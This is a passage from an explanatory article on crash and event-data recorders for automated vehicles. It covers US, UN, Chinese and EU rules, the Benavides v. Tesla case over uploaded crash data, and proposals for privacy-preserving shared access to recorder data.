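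| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Main contents | Would it reveal spoofing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 49 CFR Part 563 | In force; 20-second record phased in from 2028 | Speed, pedals, belts and airbags around a crash | No |
| NHTSA crash-reporting order | Third amended version in force since June 2025; NHTSA has asked to renew the collection | Company reports on certain crashes | Only if the company found it |
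| UN Regulation 160 | In force; amendments under discussion | Similar to the US recorder | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Mode changes, takeover requests, severe failures | No, but it may show when the system gave up |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted in June 2026 | Time-stamped events and data around a trigger | Sometimes, by comparing sensors |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | In force for newly approved models since 1 January 2026 | Time-stamped events and data around collisions | Sometimes, by comparing sensors |
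| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Software changes, and safety decisions of self-learning machines | No, but it may reveal altered software |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Automatic event logs | Depends on what the maker logs |

The two EU laws set how long data must be kept but leave much of what to record unspecified. Machinery makers must make it possible to trace new versions of safety software for five years and to keep data on the safety decisions of self-learning machines for one year. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but its logging duty does not apply directly to road vehicles.

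National rules will still differ. China's representative told the UN forum that her country's rules build on the draft but are more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The United States takes part through a parallel global regulation, which has no effect there without a separate national process, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

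What triggers a recording matters as much as which data it includes. If an attack makes a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody is following closely enough to hit it, the car may save no data even though the attack worked. A proposed amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, apparently to Regulation 160, would make automatic emergency braking a trigger and add a timer for synchronising pre-event data. The UN group is still discussing how to treat near misses. In March 2026 it chose ten samples a second rather than two, despite industry objections about the burden, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the two sides still disagreed about recording frequency in June.

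### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his dropped phone, and his foot on the accelerator overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

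Within minutes of the impact, the car bundled its video and sensor data, uploaded the bundle to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. The plaintiffs' forensic specialists then copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the upload. Tesla located the data after that and denied having hidden it on purpose. According to the plaintiffs' expert, the data showed that Autopilot was steering and that the car never alerted the driver to take over.

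On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict doesn't show how much the recovered data influenced the jury, which also heard evidence about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. But speed and accelerator data alone would have fitted Tesla's account well, since they showed the driver pressing the pedal.

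One party to the dispute held the only complete copy of the package, which caused the problem in this case without any intruder attacking the recorder. If the car had also sent a hash of the package to an independent body, the plaintiffs could have proved in 2019 that the package existed, but they would still have needed the package itself to learn what Autopilot did.

### Who may read the record

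The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka had proposed a broader remedy in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), which was to equip every robot and autonomous system with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and the relevant internal state so that investigators could find out why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible. Winfield and Jirotka also argued that the public is unlikely to trust such machines without this transparency. In 2022 they and their colleagues published a draft open standard for recorders in social robots.

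The aviation model is harder to apply to a home robot or a car because of privacy. An airliner's recorder documents professionals at work and is analysed by a public authority, whereas a care robot's would record what happens in somebody's bedroom. Even a short series of times and positions can reveal where a car's owner lives, worships or sees a doctor, and cameras record passers-by without their consent. An anonymous commenter on the US rule asked for clear limits on third-party access and strong data security. Under the UN's draft guidance, set out in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car's own display should show when automated driving was switched on or off, but data protection rules would restrict access to the exact times.

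Manufacturers have other reasons to limit the record or control access to it. Raw data can expose trade secrets or help an attacker find weaknesses, and outsiders who don't know how the software works may misread it. CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requiring too much data would needlessly raise the cost of cloud storage. Accident victims can argue that a manufacturer facing a large claim should not decide which of its own data are relevant.

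In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes event recorder data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, with exceptions such as court orders. The Act does not cover the much richer data that a car sends to its manufacturer. A group from the engineering association IEEE wants NHTSA to adopt a standard that locks the recorder with encrypted digital keys but keeps it open to the owner and others with a legal right of access. The UN's draft guidance requires DSSAD data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, wherever the data are stored. Such an interface is of little use if only the manufacturer holds the decryption key.

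Splitting the decryption key would answer most of these objections. The recorder could encrypt its images and positions so that any two of three parties, say the owner, the manufacturer and the accident investigation authority, can open them. The manufacturer could not read the record alone or block an investigation by refusing to help. Trade secrets would need separate protection in court, since the other two parties could open a record without the manufacturer's consent. If nothing had happened, the car could delete the images after 30 seconds and keep only the hashes and the slow log.
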